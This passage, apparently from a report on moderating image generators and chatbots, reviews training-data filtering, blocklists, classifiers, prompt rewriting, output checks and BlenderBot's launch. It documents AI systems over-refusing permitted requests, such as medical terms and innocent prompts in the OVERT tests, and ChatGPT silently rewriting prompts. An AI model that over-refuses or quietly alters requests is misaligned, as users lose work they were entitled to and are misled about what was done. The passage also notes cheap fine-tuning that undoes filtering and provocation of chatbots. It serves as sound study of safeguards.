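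Harmless elements can combine into harmful pictures in the same way. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) tested 13 image generators with requests that combined individually harmless things into harmful or sensitive scenes. Models that followed prompts more closely failed more often. Three kinds of defence, including erasing concepts from the trained model, failed on previously unseen combinations.

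A developer can sometimes prevent a model from combining two subjects in harmful ways by removing one of them from the training data. Mostaque defended the removal of nudity from Stable Diffusion 2.0 by saying, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." (NSFW means "not safe for work".) A model that can draw both could combine them into images of child abuse. Stability AI could do without nudity more easily than without children, but no element of political satire is as easy to do without.

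Text models show a similar divide. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about potentially dangerous biology before training language models. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without hurting their performance on unrelated ones. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text had produced less robust results. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. If they are right, filtering would probably not stop a model from mocking a minister, since that takes no rare facts.

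In the same experiments, filtering also didn't stop the models from answering the biology questions well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. An image generator that accepts uploads probably has the same weakness, since a user could supply a photograph of a politician missing from its training data.

Developers can filter text more finely than images. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep language models from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous skills, while preserving their knowledge of biology. They compared deleting whole documents with removing only the medical tokens, the words and word fragments that the models process. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens did less damage to biology. It was also far more effective in their largest model, which became no better at predicting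 medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Deleting documents made the model equivalent to an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

Developers now publish much less about their own filtering than OpenAI did for DALL-E 2. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) covers it in a few sentences. The company reduces personal information in the data and uses safety classifiers to "prevent or reduce" harmful material, such as sexual content involving a minor. OpenAI doesn't report how much material it removes or any test of whether the filters changed who appears in the pictures. Most of the document describes the checks OpenAI runs on requests and finished images.

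### Why it matters most for open-weight models

OpenAI can rely on those later checks because every request passes through its servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the checks out, and the developer cannot recall the files. Removing material from the training data is therefore one of the few ways a developer can limit what a downloaded model produces.

Filtering is harder to undo than a trained refusal, but it isn't permanent. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the missing biology, the models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. Even so, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the safeguard would cost less than 100 dollars in computing if the attacker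 already has suitable data. They withheld viral proteins from models that learn from protein sequences, then restored the lost performance for about 80 dollars or less.

Filtering an open-weight model protects best against material that users would struggle to find for themselves. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology dataset they used belongs to a collection that cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, and that truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Pornography, by contrast, is free and plentiful. Mostaque himself told critics that they could fine-tune Stable Diffusion to restore what the company had removed, and a group called Unstable Diffusion was already planning to raise money for unrestricted models.

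Hacking is difficult to remove from training data because much of it is ordinary programming. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model made by further training its earlier Kimi K3. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during this extra training. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both before the open release but kept the general coding tasks.

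Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on the full data. Each model had three attempts per task to attack recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The full-data version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released one 81 percent. The older K3 had solved 33.3 percent, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The removals therefore undid only about a sixth of the new model's gain over K3.

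One likely reason is that finding a flaw in a program takes the same skills as fixing one, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills. The company also started from K3, so whatever K3 had learned about security probably remained. Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company says the model met this goal because closed models already on the market were better at hacking. To promise that the model wouldn't help hackers, Moonshot would have needed a far larger drop than 9.5 points.

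## Screening requests and finished images

A developer that runs an image generator on its own servers can check every request before the model generates an image, and every image before the user sees it. These checks can stop forbidden scenes that filtering the training data cannot prevent.

Suppose a hospital asks for a watercolour of a surgeon's hands during an operation, to illustrate a leaflet for nervous patients. Depending on the system, the request may go through a blocklist, a prompt classifier, a model that rewrites it, a check of any photograph the hospital attaches and a check of the finished watercolour. Any one of these checks can stop the picture, so adding more reduces under-blocking but tends to increase over-blocking. If five checks each wrongly stopped 2 percent of permitted requests, and their mistakes were unrelated, almost 10 percent of permitted requests would fail.

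### Word lists

A blocklist is the simplest check. It costs almost nothing to run, and a developer can add a word as soon as a problem appears. Midjourney blocked the word "arrest" after fake photographs of Donald Trump's arrest spread in March 2023, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney now has an easy mode and a new AI moderation system*. The block also affected harmless requests, such as an arrest scene for a crime comic.

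In early 2023, Midjourney's list of banned words blocked prompts containing the medical terms "placenta", "cervix" or "fallopian tubes". PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023) describes the ban as a temporary measure against shocking images, and adds that the system sometimes temporarily locked out people who tried the words. Prompts with "liver" and "kidney" were accepted, according to The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023). Its writer asked Midjourney and DALL-E 2 for abortion pills in the style of Matisse, and both refused. Midjourney's reply identified "abortion" as a banned word, while DALL-E 2's stated only that the request might not follow its content policy.

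The hospital's request might well have failed too. *Here is a full list of Midjourney banned words* (Demirkol, 2023), an unofficial list published that August, includes "surgery" and "organs". This is weak evidence, because Midjourney had by then announced a replacement for its word list.

Word lists block harmless requests because a program that matches letters cannot tell which meaning the user intends. One DALL-E 2 user reported that the system rejected "The Netherlands is known for its dikes", presumably because "dike" is also a spelling of a slur. The same sentence with "dunes" went through. Another user traced a rejection to the word "skin". OpenAI did not explain these rejections, so the users had to find the cause by changing one word at a time.

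Lists also miss some forbidden requests, because people can describe the same scene in other words. A prompt can describe a gory accident without using any term on a gore list, and the model will still draw it. In its DALL-E 3 system card, OpenAI calls harmless words that lead to forbidden pictures "visual synonyms" and names them as a weakness of prompt checks in general. Adding these synonyms to the list would block still more innocent requests. Bill Howe, a researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that locking down prompts produces "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives".

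Blocklists work better for names than for other words, because names have fewer innocent meanings. OpenAI kept blocklists in DALL-E 3, including a list of living artists whose style users might ask for.

### Classifiers that score the whole prompt

A prompt classifier scores the whole request, so the words around a term such as "dikes" can lower the score. Midjourney moved to this approach in 2023 with version 5.1 of its generator. A fast model scanned each prompt. If it flagged one, the user could object, and a more powerful model reviewed the objection. The Decoder reports that Midjourney allowed 25 objections a day, not counting successful ones, because this review was "quite expensive". The company hoped the system would give innocent prompts an almost 100 percent chance of getting through, but it published no results with the announcement.

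Classifiers have trouble with material unlike their training examples. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* that a trained classifier adapts poorly when the developer changes its content policy. Some newer filters use a general model that processes both text and images and can apply a written policy without further training, although someone has to write that policy carefully. Zhang and colleagues tested five filters against 14 kinds of risky content, from pornography to political metaphors, and none recognised every kind.

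Filters do even worse on content that is offensive only within a particular culture. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) tested harmful prompts on five generators that share a prompt filter. The filter passed 98.9 percent of the culture-specific prompts and 92.1 percent of comparable general ones. Each generator also had its own image filter. On a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, 94.4 percent of the culture-specific prompts and 83.6 percent of the general ones passed both filters. These filters were poor at catching either kind, so the result is weak evidence about the stronger checks of a commercial service, but it shows that a developer should test its filters on harmful content from the countries it serves.

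### Choosing the threshold

The numbers below illustrate what a choice of threshold can cost. They are not measurements.

Suppose an image generator receives 1,000,000 requests, and 1 percent of them, or 10,000, break the rules. A classifier screens the requests with 95 percent recall, so it stops 9,500 violations and misses 500. Its false positive rate is 2 percent, so it also blocks 19,800 of the 990,000 permitted requests. Only about a third of the 29,300 requests it blocks actually break the rules.

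The developer can then move the threshold, with results such as these:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Violations stopped | Violations missed | Permitted requests blocked | Correct share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 80% | 0.5% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4,950 | 62% |
| Original | 95% | 2% | 9,500 | 500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| Lower | 99% | 6% | 9,900 | 100 | 59,400 | 14% |

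Lowering the threshold from the higher setting to the original one stops 1,500 more violations but blocks 14,850 more permitted requests, or about 10 for each violation. Lowering it again stops only 400 more violations and blocks another 39,600 permitted requests, or 99 for each. Many people would accept blocking 99 permitted requests to stop an image of child abuse, but hardly anyone would to stop a rude cartoon. A developer should therefore set a separate threshold for each rule.

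A second check like Midjourney's can improve on all three rows. Suppose a stronger, more expensive model reviews the 29,300 blocked requests, releases 90 percent of the innocent ones and mistakenly releases 5 percent of the violations. That leaves only 1,980 permitted requests blocked, and 82 percent of the remaining blocks are correct. The system misses 975 violations instead of 500, and the stronger model reviews fewer than 3 in every 100 requests. Midjourney ran its second check only when people objected, so those who assumed the block was right didn't get one.

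Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, measured the trade-off on real systems. They wrote innocent prompts that sound dangerous, such as a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy buildings in the game Minecraft, and harmful counterparts for them:

| System | Innocent prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
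| Google's Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL-E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The refusal rates for innocent prompts are far higher than ordinary users would see, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model often refused. Systems that handled harmful prompts more safely generally refused more innocent ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would be a perfect match. But DALL-E 3 through the API refused fewer innocent prompts and more harmful ones than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro, so a better filter can improve both figures. Cheng and colleagues credit its language-model text filter. They suspect that ChatGPT uses the same filters with stricter settings because it serves the general public.

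Some refusals had little to do with how harmful the prompt was. Among prompts about illegal activities, DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74 percent of the innocent ones and only 67 percent of the harmful ones. In one pair, it refused a video game scene about planning a smuggling route but accepted a realistic picture of smugglers planning theirs.

Newer filters can still block harmless prompts that resemble forbidden ones. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) describes a filter that can stop an image partway through generation, which saves computation. After the researchers adapted it with 200 of Cheng and colleagues' prompts, it still stopped images from some of the other harmless prompts, particularly on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

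### Rewriting the prompt

When OpenAI built DALL-E 3 into ChatGPT in October 2023, it placed a language model between the user and the image generator. ChatGPT expands a short request into a detailed prompt, which usually gives a more interesting picture. OpenAI also uses this step to make prompts comply with its rules, for example by replacing a branded object with a generic one or removing a politician's name. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* calls this a "stealth moderation system".

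Rewriting a request is gentler than refusing it, since the user still gets a picture. A hospital that wants an image of surgery for a leaflet might receive clean gloved hands under a lamp, which would suit the leaflet well. A surgeon who needed a realistic incision for a lecture would get the same picture, and might not learn that ChatGPT had changed the request.

Rewriting prompts can also add unwanted details. ChatGPT added people's ethnicity and appearance to vague prompts so that the pictures would show a wider range of people. In OpenAI's example, the rewritten version of a prompt about tiny potato kings included a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman among the potato citizens. OpenAI tried sending prompts through a second language model, which raised the score for following its rewriting guidelines from 64.0 to 77.1. These scores are meaningful only relative to each other.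 The company launched without the second model because of the delay and other effects on users.

Cheng and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rephrase harmless prompts that sounded sexual or illegal, to test whether image generators would refuse fewer of them. DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74 percent of the original illegal-sounding prompts but only 3 percent of the rewritten ones. However, human judges found that only 44 percent of the rewritten prompts kept the original meaning. Adding harmless context, such as an educational purpose, usually preserved the meaning better than replacing the sensitive words.

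### Checking uploaded photographs

Many image generators now edit photographs, so developers also have to check what users upload. In 2022, OpenAI had DALL-E 2 reject uploads containing realistic faces, which also prevented harmless edits to family photographs.

OpenAI allowed such edits for adults in ChatGPT's March 2025 image generator. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes several checks on uploads. One compares each image with a database of known child abuse material. OpenAI rejects confirmed matches, reports them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and bans the account. It also uses a classifier to detect new material, which matching cannot find.

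Another classifier estimates whether an upload shows a realistic adult, a realistic child or neither, because OpenAI did not allow edits to realistic pictures of children at launch. The company tuned it to label doubtful cases as children. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, it recognised 97 percent of the pictures of children, but a fifth of the pictures it labelled "child" showed something else. The system could therefore refuse to edit young-looking adults' photographs of themselves. The tuning still seems reasonable given the harm that edited pictures of children could cause.

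An uploaded image and a prompt may break a rule only in combination, as when a user uploads a portrait of a colleague and asks the model to add handcuffs and a police van. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI analyses the image and prompt together to catch malicious edits.

### Checking the finished picture

A developer also has to check the finished image because a model can produce something the user never requested. An early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes drew suggestive pictures from innocent prompts, including one about a person having a picnic in a park. Thalen reports in *Midjourney wants people to flag inappropriate AI art* that version 6 of Midjourney produced naked women when a researcher repeatedly asked for photographs of a beach party. A prompt filter could have prevented this only by blocking requests for beach parties.

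OpenAI built an image classifier for DALL-E 3 to find "racy" pictures, meaning nudity or sexual content. The company first labelled the training images automatically according to their prompts, assuming that an unsafe prompt gives an unsafe picture. But prompts flagged by its text filter often gave harmless pictures, so OpenAI corrected the labels with a Microsoft image-analysis tool, after people had checked 1,024 images to find the best cut-off for the tool's scores.

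The classifier also missed small offensive areas in otherwise innocent pictures. To correct this, OpenAI took 100,000 harmless images and pasted a racy picture over a fifth of each. It also made matching images with a harmless picture in the same place, because the classifier might otherwise have learned only to detect pasted rectangles. The final system also scored three overlapping parts of each image and used the highest score.

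On 64 difficult images, many with only a small offensive area, the first version of the classifier caught 1 and the final version caught 50. On another test set, the final version wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of acceptable images, down from 22.3 percent, while its recall stayed at about 88 percent. Most of this reduction came from correcting the labels and adjusting the training settings. Moving the threshold alone could not have reduced false alarms this much while keeping recall steady.

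When the classifier flagged a picture from DALL-E 3, the system could run the prompt again while the classifier steered the model away from racy results. For an innocent request, the best outcome is that the user gets an acceptable picture instead of an error message. OpenAI tested its final safeguards on prompts chosen to provoke accidental racy images, and 0.7 percent still produced one.

Users often cannot tell which check stopped them. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* tested five generators with 161 prompts about subjects that carry social stigma, and the systems censored 24 percent of the 805 attempts. Most of these blocks occurred at the prompt, and prompts for "an obese person" and "a person with severe acne" were among the most censored in their category. DALL-E 3 in Microsoft's Image Creator also returned black screens, blurred pictures,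 requests for a more specific prompt, or fewer than the usual four images, in which case users may not realise that a filter removed any.

### The reasoning monitor

OpenAI introduced a reasoning monitor with its March 2025 image generator. The monitor is a model that can process both text and images, trained to work through OpenAI's content policies before deciding whether a picture breaks them. An ordinary classifier might give a hospital's watercolour a high score because it contains blood. If the policy clearly distinguishes medical illustrations from gore, a reasoning monitor can also take that into account.

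OpenAI built a test of this system from conversations with outside testers who had tried to break the rules. The prompt and image checks scored 95.5 percent for avoiding unsafe results and 94.1 percent for avoiding wrongful refusals. When OpenAI added the chat model's trained refusals, the first score rose to 97.1 percent and the second fell to 85.6 percent. On prompts meant to resemble real use, the score for avoiding wrongful refusals was above 99 percent with or without the chat model's refusals. The extra layer thus had little effect on ordinary users but was much more of a nuisance to people working near the edge of the rules, including artists and journalists.

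OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, shows the benefit of checking both the prompt and the finished image. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules, and an automated grader judged that 685 of the images did. The prompt check alone would have caught 77.2 percent of these, and the image check alone 87.3 percent. Together they caught 658, or 96.1 percent, and missed 27. If the two checks' mistakes had been unrelated, about 20 images would have escaped both, so the checks mostly missed different images.

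The same model has a thinking mode, which plans a picture before drawing it and often turns a forbidden request into a safe image. In the test, 6.7 percent of its images broke the rules, compared with 22 percent in standard mode. The two checks caught 87.5 percent of these violations, a smaller share than in standard mode, perhaps because thinking mode had already prevented the obvious ones. About 0.8 percent of all thinking-mode images both broke the rules and escaped the checks, almost the same as the 0.9 percent in standard mode.

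ChatGPT Images 2.5 followed in September 2026 in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. A language model first compares each request with the policy, a step that OpenAI had described in April as the work of classifiers. If the request passes, the reasoning monitor checks all the text and images going into the generator, and then checks the finished picture. OpenAI tested the whole system with deliberately difficult prompts and reported the share that led to a visible violation:

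| Category | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Flare | Images 2.5 Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.64% | 1.41% | 1.09% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.71% | 0.35% |
| Sexual | 2.07% | 1.04% | 0.52% |

Sunburst's overall rate is a third lower than that of Images 2.0, but none of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The individual categories contain very few failures. OpenAI does not give the counts, but the percentages fit a set of about 280 political prompts, of which three produced a violation with Images 2.0 and one with Sunburst. For sexual content, they fit about 190 prompts, with four violations and one. Even if Sunburst fixed three of the four sexual failures and added none, three changes in the same direction could easily occur by chance. For prompts about wrongdoing, Sunburst's rate was slightly higher than that of Images 2.0.

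The results for Images 2.0 also differ between April (0.9 percent) and September (1.64 percent). OpenAI does not explain the difference, but the tests appear to have used different prompts or ways of counting. Only figures from the same test can be compared reliably, and none of them estimates how often violations appear in everyday use.

The larger gap is that the September test does not measure over-blocking. OpenAI wrote every prompt to provoke a violation, so a system that refused all requests would have scored a perfect 0 percent. Sunburst stopped 21.9 percent of the difficult prompts, significantly fewer than the 23.1 percent for Images 2.0, and turned more of them into safe pictures. This may mean that it also blocks fewer permitted requests, but only a test that includes such requests could show that. OpenAI published results from a test of this kind in March 2025.

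### Warnings, suspensions and review

Blocks can also count against the user. The forum thread *Dall-E 2 false positives for content violations* begins with a rejected prompt for an anime drawing of an Australian man in a Japanese town. The rejection message included the warning, "Further policy violations may lead to an automatic suspension of your account." OpenAI said on its help page that staff reviewed these automatic suspensions by hand after they took effect and restored access right away if a suspension was unjustified. One suspended user said the offending prompt was a description of chicken in sauce that ChatGPT had written.

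OpenAI also looked for violations among images that had already passed its filters. By May 2022, users had made more than 3 million images with DALL·E 2, and OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of those that users downloaded or shared, according to *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022). Human reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of the flagged images as violations, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible. Even if users had downloaded or shared every image, there would have been at most about 1,500 flagged images and 450 confirmed violations.

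Without the reviewers, most of the penalties would have been mistakes. These figures do not measure how many violations the automatic system missed, because the 30 percent covers only flagged images. They also come from the small group of trusted users who had early access.

Automatic penalties are especially hard on frequent users. At the 2 percent false positive rate from the illustration, users who send 100 permitted requests would have two wrongly blocked on average. If mistakes were random and the system suspended accounts after three blocks, about a third of these users would be suspended without having broken a rule. A developer can avoid this by counting only violations that a person or a stronger model has confirmed.

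OpenAI now presents a warning as a chance to change course. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* states that a warning is not an immediate suspension, but that continued violations can lead to permanent deactivation. Users can appeal through a link in the warning email. The page also lists attempts to get round the filters as a reason for a warning. This is awkward for honest users, because rewording a wrongly blocked prompt can look like such an attempt. One DALL-E 2 user gave up on a parody of Edward Hopper's painting *Nighthawks* after several rewordings brought a threat of suspension.

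OpenAI also reviews past conversations for biological dangers, such as diagrams that could help someone make a toxin. Automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse, and the company suspends some accounts when it finds a continuing pattern, which is much better evidence of intent than one blocked picture.

At Midjourney, a community moderator can warn users, give them a time-out or block them. The company is stricter about its image editor, where anyone who tries to break the guidelines faces suspension or a ban without a refund. These penalties also discourage people from testing the filters. The researchers who sent 161 prompts to five generators found Midjourney particularly hard to study because repeated rejections could get them banned. Midjourney banned Tim Boucher, the researcher who had reported the beach party pictures.

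## Keeping a chatbot off a topic

A chatbot's filter has to follow a whole conversation, whereas an image filter can judge a single request and picture. The same words may be harmless at one point in a conversation and offensive at another. When a tester told BlenderBot, Meta's 2020 chatbot, that women belong in the home, its reply began, "They sure do." No word list would contain that phrase, and a classifier given only those words would not flag them.

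The example comes from *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, a 2020 study by Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook (now Meta). They paid people to chat with several versions of the bot and goad it into saying something unacceptable. Each further message in a conversation raised the odds of an unacceptable reply by about 15 percent. Xu and colleagues think this was because the testers were learning the weaknesses of the particular bot they were talking to.

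A chatbot that avoids a subject also needs something else to say. If a user claims that an election was stolen and the bot suggests talking about paddleboarding, it neither repeats the claim nor disputes it. The user may think the bot is malfunctioning or hiding something.

### Meta's methods of 2020

Xu and colleagues started with a version of BlenderBot trained on 1.5 billion examples of Reddit discussion and then on politer conversations written by paid workers. They tested it on 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a bot. Without any safeguards, only 55 percent of its replies were acceptable.

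Their simplest remedy was a separate classifier that checked both the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If it flagged either, the system sent a stock reply that began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" or changed the subject to one of 1,087 safe topics, chosen at random. In one example, a user called old people gross and the bot offered to talk about the singer Gary Numan.

With this classifier in place, 87.2 percent of the replies to the difficult conversations were acceptable. A second classifier, also trained on more than 5,000 of the testers' hostile conversations, raised the figure to 94.4 percent. On hostile conversations, the second classifier had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 80.8 when it saw the earlier turns and 78.3 when it saw only the latest message. Similar classifiers that had never trained on such attacks scored about 61. In this test,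 training on hostile conversations therefore helped much more than seeing the earlier turns.

The team also tried to train the safe behaviour into the model. They ran a classifier over the training conversations and, wherever it flagged a message or the reply to it, replaced the reply. A model trained on the altered conversations learned to change the subject on its own. This suits a downloadable model, because anyone who downloads it can leave out a separate classifier. But only 75.6 percent of the model's replies to the difficult conversations were acceptable, well below the share when the same classifier ran separately.

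Too much training on substitute replies makes a bot useless. One version trained this way from the beginning changed the subject in 97.2 percent of its replies to Reddit discussions. It still wasn't safe, since only 68.3 percent of its replies to the difficult conversations were acceptable.

Word lists were the least effective method. Xu and colleagues blocked the model from using listed words as it composed a reply. An automatic classifier flagged 10 percent of the model's replies to Reddit discussions before the change and between 7.9 and 9.1 percent after it. The drop was small because the model could still write offensive replies using only permitted words.

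### A classifier for politics and religion

All these methods look for offensive language, but a polite conversation can also do harm. A bot that takes a side on abortion may upset users who disagree, and one that gives bad medical advice may injure someone. Xu and colleagues therefore built another classifier to recognise politics, religion, drug use, medical advice, and a combined category of sexual content, relationships and dating. They chose these subjects partly because they were sensitive and partly because training data was available.

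The data came from Reddit, where users sort themselves into forums by subject. The team collected public lists of forums about each topic, counted every other forum as safe, and trained the classifier to guess the topic from part of a discussion. The team didn't have to label messages by hand and could repeat the process as new controversies arose. The labels were rough, however, because people in religious forums also talk about other subjects, and religion also comes up in forums counted as safe, such as those about football.

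To check the result, the team paid pairs of people to discuss the topics, which produced 131 conversations:

| Topic | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| Religion | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| Drugs | 89.0% | 79.7% |
| Medical advice | 82.4% | 70.8% |
| Sexual content and relationships | 77.7% | 32.1% |

The classifier missed more than a quarter of the medical examples and two thirds of those about sex and relationships. Xu and colleagues suspect that it did badly on the last category because the Reddit forums were about sexual content while the paid workers mostly discussed dating. The precision figures are also too favorable, because every test conversation was about one of the sensitive topics. The test therefore did not measure how often the classifier would interrupt a chat about a harmless topic such as cooking.

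In the same conversations, sensitive subjects rarely came with offensive language. The ordinary safety classifier flagged only 9.6 percent of the examples, so a developer that wants to keep a bot off politics cannot rely on a filter for insults.

### What avoidance cost

Xu and colleagues measured the trade-off in three ways. They counted acceptable replies to the difficult conversations and how often each bot changed the subject in ordinary chat. They also showed people one conversation with the original bot and one with a modified bot, and asked which bot they would rather talk to for a long time.

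| Version of BlenderBot | Acceptable replies when provoked | Subject changed in ordinary chat | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.0% | none | |
| Topic classifier only | 73.3% | 8.0% | 37% |
| Safety classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% | 45% |
| Safety and topic classifiers | 92.2% | 8.0% | 50% |
| Classifier trained on attacks | 94.4% | 0.3% | 47% |
| The same, with topic classifier | 96.6% | 4.8% | 51% |
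| Subject changes trained into the model | 75.6% | 0.0% | 46% |

Adding the topic classifier to the best safety classifier was not worthwhile for a bot meant for casual conversation. It made about 4 more of the 180 replies acceptable, but it raised the share of ordinary replies that changed the subject from 0.3 to 4.8 percent. If these interruptions occurred at random, a user would meet at least one in about 3 percent of ten-reply conversations without the topic classifier and 39 percent with it.

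It is less clear whether users minded the subject changes. The bot with only the topic classifier lost to the original by 37 to 63, the only statistically significant difference in the table. The bot with both the safety and topic classifiers changed the subject just as often but tied with the original, so frequent subject changes cannot fully explain the first bot's loss. Xu and colleagues could not explain the difference between the two results, which may be partly due to chance.

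They did find that the kind of substitute mattered. A model trained to give the stock reply lost to the original by 40 to 60, a significant difference. One trained to switch to a random new topic, which at least gives the user something to talk about, lost by only 46 to 54. For deployment, the team preferred the safety classifier to the topic classifier, which interrupted about three times as often.

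### BlenderBot 3's safeguards

Meta reused much of this design in BlenderBot 3 in 2022, which could search the internet and remember facts about the user. The bot's predecessor had relied on safe behaviour trained into the model, but the team returned to a separate classifier because its tests suggested that a classifier was safer and just as engaging.

Meta AI's technical report describes several layers of safeguards. Meta trained the model on examples of how to recover gracefully after saying something offensive. A safety classifier and a keyword list checked each user's message, then checked the bot's reply before the user saw it. If either flagged a problem, the bot changed the subject. Separate checks looked for mentions of suicide or self-harm and for medical issues such as covid, and returned prepared messages. Users could report replies that got past these checks by clicking a thumbs-down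 icon and choosing a reason, and the bot then apologised.

This description of the live system includes no check for politics or religion, even though Meta AI said publicly that the bot tried to change the subject when it detected a sensitive topic.

The test figures were mixed. Meta AI tested the raw model, without the outer checks, by counting the replies that at least one of three automatic tools flagged as unsafe:

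| Kind of message | First BlenderBot | BlenderBot 3, largest version |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Realistic everyday messages | 15.6% | 4.4% |
| Unsafe | 26.1% | 21.7% |
| Unsafe and written to provoke | 16.1% | 27.8% |

The new model was much better with ordinary users but considerably worse with people trying to provoke it. Its safety therefore depended heavily on the outer checks, and Meta AI's report included examples of conversations that got past them.

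The safety system did not check whether replies were true. In short conversations with paid testers, 2.1 percent of the largest model's replies contained a factual error, a lower rate than for earlier versions. The bot often copied text from its search results, which made its answers more specific but carried over errors from out-of-date or unreliable pages.

### The launch

The demo opened on Friday 5 August. Over the weekend, the Wall Street Journal reporter Jeff Horwitz posted screenshots of the bot claiming that Donald Trump was still president. In another screenshot, according to Hearing, it described Jews as "overrepresented among America's super rich". By Monday, Bloomberg News' *Meta's AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022) had compared the bot with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that praised Hitler in 2016 and went offline within 48 hours.

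Users needed no special skill to get these replies. When the technology writer Gruber (2022) asked the bot who had won the 2020 election, it answered, "Trump did, but only because of voter fraud." JNS's *Anti-Semitic robots* records a test on 11 August, almost a week after launch, in which the bot still named Trump as the current president.

Meta kept the demo running. Joelle Pineau, who led its fundamental AI research, wrote that it was "painful to see some of these offensive responses" but that public demos were necessary for building robust systems. The company had warned users that the bot could make untrue or offensive statements and made them promise not to provoke it on purpose.

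Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, thought Meta's defence fair enough for an experiment. He added that opening the demo only in the United States probably spared Meta trouble in countries such as Germany, which takes a harsh view of Holocaust denial, but risked giving later versions an American bias. The defence is reasonable for offensive remarks, since Meta could not have predicted every insult, but weaker for the election, because before the launch Meta could have asked the chatbot who was president.

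### What the conversations showed

Meta later released the conversations that users had agreed to share. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 353,000 conversations, with over 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback. It analyses about 228,000 of these in detail, from the launch to mid-November 2022.

The researchers called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5 percent of its messages. By this rough measure, about 30 percent of users had adversarial conversations. Paid raters judged 2.4 percent of the bot's messages in these conversations inappropriate, compared with 0.6 percent in other conversations.

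Overall, the raters put the share of inappropriate bot messages at 1.1 percent, while users had flagged only 0.1 percent. Across the 2.76 million bot messages in the analysis, those rates amount to roughly 30,000 and 2,800 messages. Most people who see a bad reply do not report it, so the users' rate, which Meta had cited in its defence that August, appears to have been about ten times too low.

Users' reports of inappropriate messages were also unreliable, as raters considered 46 percent of the flagged messages to be good replies. Some users may have been careless, and others may have been trying to mislead the bot, which was supposed to learn from their feedback. In a test where half of the people giving feedback were trolls, ordinary training produced a model with a 31 percent error rate, according to Meta AI. Removing suspicious users along with suspicious messages cut this to 12 percent.

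Meta used the feedback to train a new model, BlenderBot 3x, to produce more of the replies people liked and fewer of those they did not. Raters judged 94.4 percent of its replies good, compared with 85.3 percent for BlenderBot 3. Xu and colleagues also found the new model safer in difficult conversations.

### Would avoiding politics have helped?

A topic classifier like the one from 2020 would probably have stopped many of the false answers about the election, because a question about who won an election is easy for it to classify. The safety classifier was less likely to stop them, because it had learned to recognise abuse and the false answers were polite.

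But a user who asked who the president is would still not have learned the name, and a suggestion to talk about something else would have been only slightly better than a wrong answer. Avoiding the topic would have hidden the bot's unreliability about current events without reducing it, and the bot would have been just as unreliable on every subject that nobody had thought to list.

It would also have done less about the antisemitic stereotypes. A user can reach them from a conversation about banking, films or rich people, none of which looks like religion or politics at the start. The bot needed to detect a stereotype wherever it appeared, which is harder than detecting a subject. Topic avoidance works best when the subject itself is dangerous, as with medical doses, and the developer has no better way to prevent errors.

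### Behaviour documents

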